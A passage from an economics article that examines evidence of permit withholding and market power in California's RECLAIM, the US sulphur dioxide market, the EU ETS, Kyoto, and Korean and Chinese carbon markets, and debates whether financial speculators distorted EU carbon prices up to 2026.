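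Suppose that for each megawatt-hour a plant generates, it spends $60 on fuel, emits 1 pound of NOx, and earns $141 from selling the electricity. It would still make money if it paid $80 for a permit to cover that pound. A seller that knew this might well ask for more than the $21 that other buyers were paying on average.

Montero thinks this explanation is not entirely consistent with the third test. A generator that had to pay a lot for permits should still have included their full cost in its bids, as it did with fuel. But poor price data and the prospect of a settlement could both make the generator appear to have counted less than the full cost. A rushed generator might therefore produce both results without planning to manipulate the market.

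Montero also raises a problem for the manipulation theory. If a regulator asked a company to justify its electricity bids, the company would have to explain why it kept paying more for permits than everyone else did. Small overpayments might go unnoticed because permit prices varied so widely, but consistently overpaying would make permit costs a weaker excuse for high bids.

### Did anyone keep permits unused?

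If power companies bought permits mainly for the receipts, they might have bought more than they used. Kolstad and Wolak suggested comparing each company's permits with its emissions for 2000 and 2001, but had not yet done so.

Power companies probably did not hold a large stock of unused permits in 2000, because power plants as a group were short of permits and any company with spare ones could have sold them at a very high price. A single company might still have held spare permits while others ran short.

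Other firms may have held too many permits. Holland and Moore tested whether RECLAIM facilities used permits from 1994 to 2006 as the theory of a competitive market predicts. According to Montero, some facilities held more permits than the theory could explain. He speculates that market power might be the reason, but Holland and Moore don't offer an explanation. RECLAIM firms also kept permits in reserve in case of late audits, so a surplus alone doesn't show that a firm was trying to influence the price. Holland and Moore say their results neither contradict the competitive theory nor conclusively support it.

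### Why it matters whether permits were a real cost

During the crisis, economists tried to work out how much of the electricity price was due to market power. They estimated what electricity would have cost in a competitive market and compared this with the actual price. Their estimates depended heavily on how they treated permits.

Joskow and Kahn (2001) made this comparison for the summer of 2000 in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market*. They treated permits as a production cost, multiplying each plant's emissions per megawatt-hour by the permit price. They found that expensive permits, combined with the fall in imports, greatly increased the competitive price of electricity. Actual prices in June, July and August were still much higher than that, and Joskow and Kahn tentatively attributed the difference to market power and related market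 flaws. They also found evidence that suppliers had withheld electricity during the most expensive hours.

In their 2002 simulation, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak also counted permits as a full cost and still found far more market power from May 2000 onwards than in the earlier period.

If the permit price was partly an excuse, both studies set the competitive price too high and understated market power. Suppose electricity sells for $150 and the plant that sets the price spends $40 per megawatt-hour on fuel and emits 5 pounds of NOx:

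| How much of the $21.11 permit price counts as a cost | Plant's cost per MWh | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $146 | $4 |
| 45% of it, as the bids implied on average | $87 | $63 |
| None of it | $40 | $110 |

Kolstad and Wolak argue that such studies should leave out a substantial part or even all of the permit cost. Leaving out all of it seems wrong, because the shortage was real and permits would have been valuable even if every buyer had tried to pay as little as possible. A competitive estimate should include the price permits would have reached in that case. If Kolstad and Wolak are right, that price was probably lower than $21.11, but their tests do not measure how much lower.

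### How much could this have raised the permit price?

Kolstad and Wolak's evidence is mainly about whether some companies overpaid for permits and used the cost to justify their electricity bids. Overpaying in this way would not necessarily have raised the price for other permit buyers.

Even if power companies did pay the reported premiums, these account for only a small part of the price spike. In 2000, power companies bought 60–67% of the expiring permits that firms sold for money. If they had all paid 30% more than everyone else, the average price would have been about 18–20% higher. But the average price of 2000 permits rose more than ninefold between 1999 and 2000.

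The companies could have had a larger effect if sellers heard about their expensive deals and began to ask everyone for more. Kolstad and Wolak's comparison of buyers could not detect such an effect, because it would have raised prices for all buyers. Their data contain no direct evidence of it, and nothing like the recorded phone calls that showed what BP's propane traders intended.

A real shortage therefore most likely caused the spike, which became worse when generators had to buy permits in a hurry. Some companies had a motive to overpay, and their bids suggest that they did not treat permit costs quite like fuel costs. This evidence makes Kolstad and Wolak's theory a plausible account of how companies took advantage of expensive permits, but it is weak evidence that the companies caused the spike.

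Unlike a corner, the strategy would not have required a large share of the permits. It also differs from raising rivals' costs, because the company gains even if its competitors pay no more for their permits. Montero thinks the strategy requires a thin permit market where prices vary from deal to deal, and sellers who cannot bid freely in the product market because they may have to justify their prices to a regulator. He therefore considers the case very specific to California.

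Kolstad and Wolak recommended regular, anonymous rounds of permit trading, with a single price for all buyers in each round. Under that system, a power company could not overpay for a few permits while buying the rest cheaply. It would have to push up the price of every permit sold in that round, including all those it needed.

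## Has anyone withheld permits in other markets?

RECLAIM was a small regional market affected by an electricity crisis, so larger markets may not behave the same way. The American sulphur dioxide market covered power plants across the country, and four companies received 43% of its early permits. If large holders routinely withheld permits, there should be some sign of it in this market.

### The American sulphur market

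The programme started in 1995 with the largest and dirtiest power plants. In 2000 it expanded to most other fossil-fuel plants, and the cap became much tighter. Companies knew this in advance and saved permits, each covering one ton. By the end of 1999 they had banked 11.65 million, about 30% of all the permits they had received.

Many observers thought this was too many, and Ellerman and Montero (2005) admit in *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking* that they once did too. To check, they calculated how many permits a competitive market would have saved, on the usual assumption that the price rises at the rate of interest until the saved permits run out.

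The calculation needs an interest rate and a forecast of what the plants would have emitted without the programme. Their central case assumed an interest rate of 4% after inflation, roughly the return on ten-year government bonds plus a small allowance for risk, and growth in uncontrolled emissions of 0.65% a year. They also tried interest rates of 3% and 5% and growth rates of zero and 1.25%. The actual bank closely followed the path calculated in the central case until the end of 1999.

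After that, companies used up their banked permits more slowly than the model predicted:

| Year | Actual use of banked permits (millions) | Predicted use | Predicted use, allowing for falling interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.25 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 2001 | 1.06 | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| 2002 | 0.90 | 1.48 | 1.21 |

Ellerman and Montero think companies had come to expect that they would need more permits. Natural gas had become expensive, which made coal plants likely to run more, and Congress was considering proposals to cut the cap by about two-thirds. These are good reasons to save permits, but a dominant seller would also release its stock slowly, so we can't tell from the total saved alone whether anyone withheld permits.

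Liski and Montero therefore looked at the four largest holders: Southern Company, American Electric Power, FirstEnergy and Allegheny Power. They added up the permits each company had received since 1995 and subtracted its emissions. By 2003 the four had a combined surplus of only 1.11 million permits on this measure, while the whole market still had 6.47 million banked. The four were also emitting more each year than their new permits covered.

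Liski and Montero expected the market's bank to run out in about 2012. They projected that, up to that date, the four companies would need more permits than they received, so they would be net buyers. Adding the next two large holders, which brought the group's share of early permits to 56%, did not change the conclusion. In their theory, only a net seller can profit from withholding permits, and the net sellers in this market included many of the smaller companies.

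The four might still have used their power as buyers to keep the price low. Liski and Montero's theory implies that a large buyer with this aim would never sell permits, because its sales would help the market use up the bank sooner. But Montero notes that by the end of 2000, American Electric Power had sold about 1.1 million permits and Southern Company about 1.5 million.

Neither study tests for market power directly, because neither had the companies' marginal abatement costs to compare with the permit price. Ellerman and Montero's method also uses only the market's total, and a large holder could raise the price substantially without changing that total much. In Liski and Montero's worked example, a sole seller raised the starting price by 55% but early abatement by only about 20%. A 20% difference in abatement might be hard to distinguish from a wrong guess about emissions growth.

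Even if companies banked the right number of permits, the price could still have been wrong. When Ellerman and Montero raised and lowered their estimate of uncontrolled emissions by 20%, the efficient price in 1995 ranged from $54 to $162 a ton, but the number of permits that companies should have banked that year stayed close to 2.1 million.

*Market Efficiency and the U.S. Market for Sulfur Dioxide Allowances* (Hitaj and Stocking, 2014) found that for several years after the market opened, the permit price did not reflect marginal abatement costs. Market power could cause such a gap, but so could inexperience. Permits were also surprisingly cheap in those years, whereas withholding would have raised their price. Analysts had expected a price of about $250, but the first official auction in 1993 cleared at $131, and by early 1996 the price had fallen below $70. One reason was that railway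 deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper in the Midwest, so plants there had already cut their emissions.

### Power companies in Europe's first carbon market

Liski and Montero's argument implies that a company that has to buy permits on balance would not withhold them to raise their price. Hintermann (2015), in *Market power in emission permit markets*, objects that a power company in this position may still want permits to be expensive. A higher permit price raises the price of electricity, and the company may earn more from that than it loses on permits.

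Suppose that a company sells *y* megawatt-hours of electricity, emits *e* tonnes and receives *a* free permits. Each extra euro on the permit price adds *k* euros to the price of a megawatt-hour. The company then earns *k·y* more from electricity and pays *e − a* more for permits, so it gains if

*a > e − k·y*

The right-hand side is Hintermann's threshold. For a company that sells 100 megawatt-hours and emits 60 tonnes, the threshold is 20 permits if *k* is 0.4. If the company gets 30 free permits, it has to buy another 30, but it still gains 10 euros for each euro the permit price rises. If *k* is 0.7, the threshold is −10, and the company would gain even if it received no free permits.

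A company above the threshold that can move the permit price has a reason to buy more permits than it needs, or to sell fewer than it could. Unlike in Misiolek and Elder's theory, it does not have to harm rival generators, because they also benefit from expensive electricity, at consumers' expense. An earlier paper, *Market Power, Permit Allocation and Efficiency in Emission Permit Markets* (Hintermann, 2010), derived a similar threshold for a company that could also move the electricity price directly. The later paper shows that power over the permit price is enough.

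Hintermann applied the theory to the ten largest power companies in the first phase of the EU ETS, from 2005 to 2007. Together they produced 29% of the market's emissions. He assumed *k* was between 0.4 and 1, roughly the range of emissions per megawatt-hour from an efficient gas plant to a coal plant. Even at 0.4, all ten companies had received more free permits than their thresholds, so all gained from a high permit price.

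To find out whether companies had acted on this motive, he then looked at how many permits they held. The first phase suits this test because companies could not bank its permits for use in the second. A company with more permits than it needed for all three years could not have been saving them for 2008.

Hintermann counted a net buyer's holdings as excessive if at any time they exceeded its emissions for the whole phase. A net seller also had to have a surplus at the end of the phase, since it might already have promised its spare permits for later delivery. Six of the ten companies met the definition. ENEL, Endesa, Iberdrola and CEZ did not, which Hintermann takes as evidence against industry-wide collusion.

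He considered two innocent explanations, the first of which was speculation. A company that expected the price to rise would buy early and sell near the end, so he checked transfers in December 2007, March 2008 and April 2008, when the last important contracts came due. RWE, E.ON and EdF received more permits than they delivered in those months. The other three delivered more than they received but still had some left over.

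The second explanation was caution, since no company knew exactly how much electricity it would generate. Hintermann had enough data to forecast the emissions of four companies. He asked whether each held more permits than it would need in all but the worst 5% of cases:

| Company | Emissions (million tonnes) | Free permits (millions) | Threshold if *k* is 0.4 (millions) | Unused permits at the end (millions) | More than caution would explain? |
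|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWE | 443 | 414 | 191 | 11.0 | Yes |
| E.ON | 292 | 257 | 55 | 5.5 | No |
| Vattenfall | 263 | 272 | 62 | 3.4 | Yes |
| EdF | 174 | 166 | −510 | 6.8 | No |
| Suez | 161 | 146 | −26 | 1.4 | Too little data |
| EnBW | 43 | 44 | −44 | 1.4 | Too little data |

He concludes that manipulation is a likely explanation for RWE's and Vattenfall's holdings and a possible one for the other four, though he does not claim to have proved it.

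The timing weakens the case against RWE and Vattenfall. The permit price was above €20 for much of the early period and at one point exceeded €30. It halved in April 2006, when the first emissions reports showed that there were too many permits, and approached zero in 2007. Hintermann's forecasts start in July 2006, when permits were already much cheaper, and in the last few months keeping a few million extra permits cost almost nothing. He thinks manipulation was most likely in the first year or two, but his data do not show whether a permit that arrived in an account had been bought that day or months earlier.

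The amounts were also small. RWE's final surplus was about 2.5% of its emissions and Vattenfall's about 1.3%. Together they held 14.4 million of the 653 million permits left over across the whole market. In hindsight, neither was close to pivotal. They may have had more influence before April 2006, when traders believed permits were scarce and many small firms had not begun to trade. In the countries for which Hintermann had data, only about half the permits belonged to plants that had traded by then. He does not estimate how much the companies' purchases raised the price.

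### Withholding electricity

A power company can also affect the permit market by running its plants less. *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?* (Mansur, 2007) studies this in the wholesale electricity market of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. In 1999, that market began letting most generators bid whatever they liked. That summer, a group of north-eastern states started a market in nitrogen oxide permits.

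Emissions fell sharply that year, and Mansur estimated how much of the fall was due to market power in electricity. He found that PECO and PPL, the two companies with the most to gain from high electricity prices, cut their emissions by about 20% relative to other firms and to their own past. He then simulated a competitive electricity market with the same fuel and permit costs. Those costs explained about 64% of the fall in nitrogen oxides, and he attributed the other 36% to market power.

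The large companies had held back electricity from their coal plants to raise its price. Their competitors replaced it, often with electricity from gas plants, which pollute less. The effect on pollution depends on the mix of plants. In California, where large and small companies alike relied on gas, holding back output could bring older and dirtier gas plants into use and increase pollution.

In the case Mansur studied, the large companies' conduct reduced the demand for permits. Someone who looked only at permit accounts might see that PECO or PPL had spare permits and suspect hoarding, when the company had simply generated less electricity. Hintermann's test has the same limitation, because it shows that a company had more permits than it needed but not why it needed so few.

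Mansur assumed that the permit market itself was competitive, so his study did not test whether anyone withheld permits. People in the industry worried about hoarding at the time. Permits cost $5,244 a ton when trading began in May 1999, enough to raise some coal plants' running costs by half. By mid-September the price had fallen to $1,093, and it later stayed around $1,000. If anyone was hoarding in May, they failed to keep the price up through the summer. Nervous buyers in a new market could also have caused the high opening price, and Mansur knew of no study that had found market power in the permit market.

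### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

Economists worried about Russia before the Kyoto market opened. Its emissions had fallen so far below its treaty allocation that it would have permits to sell without cutting emissions further. Traders called these permits "hot air".

Liski and Montero estimated what Russia might gain by withholding some of its permits. Their economic data grouped Russia with the rest of the former Soviet Union, so they treated the whole region as one seller. In a competitive market in 2010, the region would emit only 75% of its allocation and could sell the rest. To earn as much as possible, it would stop abating altogether and also withhold 18 million of its 186 million tonnes of hot air, measured in carbon. This would almost double the permit price.

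That estimate treats Kyoto's first period, 2008 to 2012, as if nothing came after it. Liski and Montero then supposed that the treaty continued until 2050 and that countries could bank permits. If allocations stayed level for 15 years and then shrank by 2% a year, the region's total allocation would match its total emissions under competition. It would eventually need all its spare permits for its own emissions, so it would have no reason to withhold any. If allocations shrank by only 1% a year and developing countries supplied fewer credits, it would again have permits to spare and could profit from withholding them.

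Russia's power as a seller therefore depended on what people expected after 2012. The long treaty that Liski and Montero imagined never came about. The United States, which would have been the largest buyer, did not ratify the protocol, and Russia did not accept a target for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. Liski and Montero's figures forecast what a government could have gained, but contain no evidence that Russia withheld permits to raise the price.

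### Carry-over limits in Korea and China

In 2017 South Korea's government limited how many permits a company could carry over to later years, because it wanted companies with a surplus to sell to those running short. The country's carbon market opened in 2015 and had 813 participants in the 2025 compliance year, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*.

Prices still briefly exceeded 40,000 won a tonne (about $28) in 2019, but they later dropped below 10,000 won as surplus permits accumulated, according to Eco-Business' *South Korea carbon prices jump nearly 50 per cent*. Asia Business Daily's *KDI "Emission Allowance Carryover Restrictions Should Be Gradually Eased"* reports that the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state-funded research body, blamed the carry-over limit for reducing demand too much. The government had set stricter climate targets, which would normally make companies save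 permits and push up today's price. Because companies could save so few, the price fell instead, and they bought cheap permits rather than investing in cleaner equipment.

KDI's explanation makes sense, but the limit cannot be the only cause, since the price was still high two years after the government introduced it. Without a large surplus, companies would have had few permits to sell. The limit increased the surplus's effect on the current price because owners could not save the extra permits for later.

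The limit did not create an active market either. In February 2025, trading volumes were still low and the government was considering cancelling an auction because of oversupply, according to S&P Global's *South Korea expands ETS to enhance market effectiveness* (2025). The government responded by letting more kinds of investors take part. It later allowed companies to trade through securities firms as well as directly on the Korea Exchange, according to Eco-Business' *South Korea opens carbon trading to securities firms in major market overhaul*.

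The outlook changed when South Korea approved its plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan caps emissions at about 2.54 billion tonnes over the five years, increases auctioning and includes a reserve to adjust the supply of permits, according to ICAP's *Korea approves Phase 4 K-ETS allocation plan for 2026–2030*. KDI had recommended such a reserve because it feared that companies would rush to stockpile permits if the government relaxed the carry-over limit. In February 2026 an auction cleared at 12,700 won, up 19% in a month, and bidders bid for 2.3 million permits when only 1.2 million were for sale, according to green.earth's *South Korea's carbon market tightens as blue carbon trading moves closer*. Eco-Business reported that the market price jumped nearly 50% as companies prepared for the tighter cap.

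That recovery casts some doubt on the idea that Korean companies were hoarding in the harmful sense, since a company that expected a tighter cap had good reason to save permits. A national surplus and low trading volumes can arise when many cautious companies each keep a small reserve, so they do not show that any one company was withholding permits to raise the price.

China's national market originally let companies bank as many permits as they liked. ICAP reports that since 2024 a company in the power sector has been able to bank only 10,000 tonnes plus one and a half times its net sales from 2019 to 2024. For steel, cement and aluminium companies, the basic amount is 100,000 tonnes.

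The formula lets a company keep 10,000 spare permits plus one and a half times the number it sells. A power company with 500,000 spare permits could keep only 10,000 if it sold none, but if it sold 196,000, it could keep the other 304,000. A company that wants to save the rest of its permits for later therefore has to sell about two-fifths of its surplus first.

This remedy is blunt because it applies equally to a large company that wants to raise the price and a small one that fears a shortage. Korea's experience also suggests that forcing companies to sell can lower the price when permits are already plentiful. The rule then most benefits companies that would rather buy permits than cut emissions.

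### Laboratory markets

Most of the uncertainty in these cases comes from not knowing what it costs companies to cut emissions. In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets those costs and can therefore calculate the competitive price exactly. Subjects trade permits for money, and the experimenter gives one of them a large share of the permits or the power to influence a product market as well.

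Hintermann's 2010 article summarises two such studies. Robert Godby (2002) tested the theories of Hahn and of Misiolek and Elder in experiments, and found that both theories predicted the subjects' behaviour better than the competitive model did. Jamie Brown-Kruse and colleagues (1995) also found that market power mattered, especially when the dominant firm could use permits to influence the product market as well as to lower its own compliance costs. This supports Hintermann's view that researchers should look at electricity profits as well as permit trades.

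The size of the effect varies with the experiment's design, so it would be a mistake to apply a laboratory percentage to a real carbon market. A power company has specialist traders and far more money at stake than a laboratory subject, which might make it better at exploiting its position. But it also has to consider regulators, lawsuits and its reputation. Although experiments can show that people given market power tend to use it, they can't establish whether RWE or American Electric Power had any.

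## Do speculators distort the price of carbon permits?

RWE and American Electric Power needed permits for their own power plants. Banks and investment funds have no emissions to cover, yet they do about three-quarters of the trading in the EU carbon market. Most of what the banks do is not a bet on the price, although several heads of government blame speculation for high permit prices.

### What banks and funds do with permits

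A factory that emits carbon dioxide this spring doesn't have to surrender permits until September of next year, and buying them now would tie up its cash. Many polluters therefore buy futures, contracts to receive permits on a set date at a price agreed today. The seller is often a bank, which buys permits at auction, holds them and delivers them when the contract expires, usually in December.

Suppose a permit costs €80 today, the December futures price is €82, and it costs a bank €1.50 to borrow €80 until then. The bank buys a permit and sells a future. If the price rises to €100 by December, the bank gains €20 on the permit and loses €18 on the future. If the price falls to €60, it loses €20 on the permit and gains €22 on the future. In both cases it makes €2, or 50 cents after interest, so it has no reason to care which way the price moves.

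Traders call this the carry trade, and it depends on the gap between the two prices. When the gap narrowed in early 2026, a trader told S&P Global (2026) that even banks with cheap financing couldn't earn enough from it, and demand at the auctions weakened.

*Cap and Trade with Imperfect Hedging* (Biais, Hombert and colleagues, 2026) found that polluters use futures from financial firms to protect themselves against price changes, and that polluters short of finance buy fewer permits outright and buy them later. As a result, a permit costs less than a set of derivatives that would deliver the same thing, and banks can profit from the difference.

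Funds mostly bet on the price. A fund that buys futures is "long" and gains if the price rises, while one that sells them is "short" and gains if it falls. The table shows average net positions in permit derivatives, in millions of permits, from *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
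| Polluters and other non-financial firms | +359 | +315 | +368 |
| Banks and investment firms | −362 | −326 | −423 |
| Investment funds | −2 | −14 | +48 |
| Others | +3 | +4 | +6 |

The banks own permits to match their large short position, so the position does not mean that they expect the price to fall. The funds have no matching holdings. In 2024 they were slightly short on average, and in 2025 they were long by 48 million permits.

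### A large share of trading is not a large share of permits

In 2025, traders exchanged contracts for 13.8 billion tonnes, about 13 times what the polluters in the market emitted. Banks and investment firms accounted for 62% of this trading by value and funds for 12%. A trader that buys and resells the same thousand permits fifty times adds 50,000 to the year's purchases but ends up holding none of them. *Uncovering Drivers of EU Carbon Futures with Bayesian Networks* (2025) cites an ESMA finding that 39% of trades in 2023 were part of low-risk strategies that exploit the gap between two prices.

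Positions are a better guide to who could squeeze the market. On an average day in 2025, 425 funds held 9% of all derivative positions, compared with 58% for banks and investment firms. The funds' net position was equivalent to 48 million permits, less than 5% of the market's surplus of 1.02 billion, and they held it in futures rather than actual permits. Many traders moved their positions into the next year's contract instead of taking delivery.

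The auctions look more worrying, because ten bidders bought almost 90% of the 589 million permits auctioned in 2025. (A chart in ESMA's report puts the share at 87%, but is labelled as 2023 data.) Only 47 firms took part during the year, although more than 10,000 installations need permits. If the ten had kept everything they bought, after a single year they would have held permits equal to about half the whole surplus.

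ESMA's final report, *Emission allowances and associated derivatives* (2022), found that the largest auction bidders passed permits on to other traders. Many auction buyers belong to polluters or act for them, since smaller polluters often lack the expertise to bid. A bank that has sold futures against its permits must deliver the permits, so it could withhold them only by first buying the futures back.

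Bid shading is still possible with so few bidders. Bidders asked for 68% more permits than were on sale, which should make shading harder, but this figure doesn't show what prices they offered.

### The price fall of early 2026

Between August 2025 and January 2026, funds bought futures for more than 100 million permits, according to ING (2026). That equalled about two months of auctions or two days of exchange trading. The spot price, for immediate delivery, then fell by 29%, from €90 in January to €64 in March, before partly recovering.

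The table shows the price alongside the news and the funds' positions. The figures on positions come from ING, except for the change over the whole quarter, which comes from ESMA. The news and the other prices come from ING, ESMA, OPIS's *EU Carbon Market Slumps to Seven-month Low on EU ETS Policy Uncertainty*, Carbon Pulse's *Headline-driven volatility set to persist in EU carbon market* (2026), GMK Center's *Carbon prices in Europe fall in February amid calls for ETS review* (2026) and EnergyMarketPrice's *EU carbon prices bounce back* (2026). All the prices except the last are for futures.

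| 2026 | Price | Policy and energy news | Funds and other traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | Above €92 | President Trump threatens to seize Greenland | Funds' long positions are almost 23% of open contracts |
| Early February | Lowest in four months | Reports say the Commission wants to phase out free permits more slowly | Analysts call the selling highly speculative |
| 11–16 February | €69.20 on the 16th | Chancellor Merz of Germany says the EU should be open to revising or postponing the system | Funds close long positions in waves |
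| By 20 February | About €73.60 | Several governments go on calling for reform | Polluters buy; funds' share is down to about 16% |
| March | €64 (spot) | Conflict in the Middle East keeps energy prices high | Funds' net long position falls significantly over the quarter |

ING's 23% and ESMA's 9% are compatible because ESMA averaged long and short positions over a year, whereas ING compared only the funds' long positions with all open contracts at their peak. The yearly average therefore doesn't show how heavily the funds were betting on higher prices by January. By ING's measure, their long positions usually made up a little over 7% of open contracts.

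The order of events suggests that policy news set off much of the fall and that fund selling made it faster and deeper. An analyst at S&P Global said that crowded bets had helped push the price up, and that the funds dropped them quickly once politicians began to talk of reform.

It was reasonable to expect a looser cap, because an EU official had suggested reducing the yearly cut in the cap from 4.4% to 3.4% of the baseline from as early as 2029. This would add permits worth 1% of the baseline in 2029, 2% in 2030 and so on, for a total of 28% by 2035. Since firms can bank permits, a larger supply later lowers the value of permits now.

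The funds that sold in February had guessed the direction of policy correctly. In July the Commission proposed smaller changes before 2036 and larger ones afterwards. It also proposed letting companies keep free permits for longer, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026). By November the EU was weakening the reform, at some risk to its 2040 climate target, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

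The reaction to the news about free permits is harder to justify. In Montgomery's benchmark, giving away more permits and auctioning fewer does not change the price if the cap stays the same. Traders may have read the reports as a sign that governments would also loosen the cap, or they may have overreacted.

Energy prices don't explain the fall well either. Expensive gas makes power companies burn more coal, so it should raise demand for permits at first. ESMA suggests that high energy prices could reduce that demand in the long run by speeding up the move to renewables.

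Something similar happened in early March 2022, when permit prices fell 30% in a few days while gas prices reached record highs. ESMA thought some traders might have sold permits to raise cash for margin calls, the extra deposits they owed on their gas contracts. If traders did the same in March 2026, part of that month's fall was unrelated to the supply of or demand for permits.

### How the regulator reached its conclusions

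ESMA found no significant problem with the market's integrity or transparency in its July 2026 report, which mainly covers 2025 and briefly discusses early 2026. The price may still have been wrong, because funds can push it too high or too low without breaking any rule.

The 2022 inquiry looked more closely at the price. Permit prices had risen by about 150% in 2021, and Poland wanted restrictions on speculators (Jones, 2022). The European Commission asked ESMA to examine who was trading and how. ESMA combined reports on derivative contracts and individual trades, daily and weekly position reports, auction results, and data from the Union Registry, the official record of who owns permits.

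ESMA also described how national regulators looked for abuse. In 2021 the Dutch regulator, which oversees the main futures exchange, received four reports of possible manipulation by traders placing orders they meant to cancel, and one concern about inside information. It found no evidence of abuse in two of the four cases or in the inside-information case, and was still investigating the other two when ESMA published its findings. Norway's regulator had received no reports, but the Norwegian exchange had handled only 250 trades in permit futures in half a year.

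ESMA compared movements in the carbon price with climate policy, energy costs and economic activity. It concluded that the price seemed to have followed these factors, and it found no major abnormality in the data. This comparison is weak evidence against a bubble, because there is so much policy news in this market that one can find a plausible reason for almost any price rise afterwards. ESMA also did not estimate what the price would have been without the funds.

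ESMA acknowledged that it had trouble establishing who traders were and where they came from. In 2025, firms outside the European Economic Area still held 49% of derivative positions, and funds based in the Cayman Islands, Bermuda and Singapore held three-quarters of all fund positions. The category "other non-financials" includes both polluters' trading arms and independent commodity traders that have no emissions to cover.

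The Union Registry is a particular weakness because many account holders have not supplied a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies each company across datasets. Without it, a regulator cannot easily combine a company's permit and futures holdings, and a trader trying to corner the market would probably hold both. ESMA asked for better coverage in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, after little progress, it recommended making the code compulsory for all trading accounts.

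### The case against the speculators

The economists Simon Quemin and Michael Pahle made the most detailed case for concern in *Is designing environmental markets as financial markets a good thing?* (2020). They sorted traders by type and behaviour and found that speculation was concentrated in futures that expire at the end of the current year, and that it seemed to have increased, especially in 2018, when the EU reformed the market.

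They also split the market's banked permits into an active part and a dormant part. As in California, the official surplus may overstate how many permits are for sale. Craig Pirrong argued in 2009 that a manipulator could use derivatives to squeeze the much smaller number of permits that people trade. ESMA agreed in 2022 that far fewer permits were available than the official total.

Suppose that owners refused to sell 900 million of the 1.02 billion surplus permits. If the funds took delivery of their 48 million, they would own about 40% of the remaining 120 million. Nobody has shown that owners are holding back this many permits, but a squeeze should become easier as the cap falls.

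*How to protect emissions trading from excessive financial speculation* (2021), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reported that the number of new financial actors, mainly funds, had more than tripled in the three years to late 2021. In it, Quemin and Pahle feared sharper price swings, bubbles and stockpiling by large funds. They wanted more data, better tests for speculation, and a dedicated authority that could restrict it if the evidence justified doing so. In the published version, *Financials threaten to undermine the functioning of emissions markets* (2022), they called their tests preliminary.

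Their evidence shows that speculation increased, but not how much it changed the price. A rising number of funds is not conclusive either, because ESMA (2021) found that the number of traders with open positions had grown at a similar rate in every category.

Some studies look for bubbles in the price itself. A common method fits past prices to the equation

*p_t = δ·p_{t−1} + ε_t*

where *p_t* is today's price, *p_{t−1}* is yesterday's and *ε_t* is a random surprise. If *δ* equals 1, the price wanders without any built-in trend. If *δ* is clearly greater than 1, each rise feeds a larger one, and economists call the price explosive. The interest on a banked permit also puts *δ* above 1, but for a single day the difference is tiny.

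Friedrich, Fries and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices*, found a long explosive period in prices that began in March 2018, when the EU adopted its reform, and concluded that the reform had set off speculation. Terranova and colleagues later found seven bubbles between 2017 and 2022, covering about 10% of trading days, according to a summary in *Tail Dependence in EU Carbon Markets* (2026). Regulatory announcements triggered six of them.

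These dates can support either side. In a permit market, an announcement about future supply is a change in the fundamentals. If traders come to believe in a tighter cap over several weeks, the price can rise explosively without anyone paying more than permits are worth. To show that there was a bubble, one would also have to show that the price rose more than the new cap justified.

Critics can also object to speculation without proving that there is a bubble. Companies use the permit price to decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment or move production abroad, so large swings can lead to expensive mistakes. High prices also invite political interference. In February 2026, President Macron of France blamed speculation and suggested that permits should cost €30–40. At about the same time, Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, called for curbs on speculation, and the Czech prime minister,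 Andrej Babiš, asked for a cap of €30, according to SteelOrbis' *EU carbon prices fall as leaders call for ETS revision*.

So funds that bought permits because they expected a shortage may have helped bring about the looser rules that prevented it. But governments were mainly worried about their industries' competitiveness, and would probably have wanted lower prices even if no fund had bought permits.

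### The case for letting them trade

Babiš also proposed admitting only firms that need permits, which would exclude the banks that sell futures to polluters. Non-financial firms had net long positions of 368 million permits in 2025. Buying these permits outright at that year's average price of €74 would have cost about €27 billion. The cost to polluters alone would be smaller, because some of these firms are commodity traders. But Biais and colleagues' results suggest that polluters with little cash would put off buying and be more exposed to a price rise.

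The ban wouldn't end speculation either. A power company can also buy far more permits than it needs, as a Czech opinion piece in Lidovky.cz points out (*Bublina bývá problém, zvlášť na trhu s povolenkami*, "Bubbles are often a problem, especially in the permit market"). Borri, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined more than a million transactions from 2005 to 2020 and found that some operators had speculated using private information.

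The same study, *Inefficiencies of Carbon Trading Markets*, suggests that some kinds of speculation are useful. About 40% of firms did not trade in a given year, and many others bought only around the surrender deadline, which was then in April, when prices were predictably high. A speculator who bought in the autumn and sold in April would have made a profit while raising the autumn price and lowering the April price.

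In *The role of speculation* (2022), Ampudia, Bua and colleagues at the European Central Bank looked for signs that speculation had driven the price of carbon permits from below €10 in 2018 to above €90 in 2022. They found little evidence that speculation had increased strongly. The share of contracts between two financial firms had hardly changed, and funds held only 0.7% of open positions in late 2021. They also cite research by Lovcha and colleagues, who found that fundamentals explained up to 90% of price fluctuations.

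The economists also divided each week's trading volume by the number of contracts still open at the end of the week. This ratio rises when speculators close their positions quickly. It had increased slowly since 2019 but was well below its levels in the market's early years.

This index would miss the kind of speculation that worries Quemin and Pahle most. Suppose traders exchange 100 contracts a week and 50 are open, so the ratio is 2. A fund then buys 50 newly created contracts and holds them. In later weeks, trading volume is unchanged but 100 contracts are open, so the ratio falls to 1 even though a large speculator has entered the market. Ampudia and colleagues acknowledge that the index treats every open position as non-speculative.

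*The role of financial operators in the ETS market* (Cludius, Galster and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Parliament, looked specifically at traders who buy permits and keep them. These traders' holdings were small and showed no clear trend. The study concluded that funds had probably had a limited effect on the price and that excluding all financial firms would do more harm than good. It favoured considering position limits if long-term holders threatened to squeeze the market.

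These two studies appeared when funds held smaller positions than in January 2026, so they don't settle whether funds distorted the price that month. The case for banks is much stronger than the case for funds, because polluters need someone to sell them futures, and funds usually aren't the sellers.

### Telling an informed bet from a distortion

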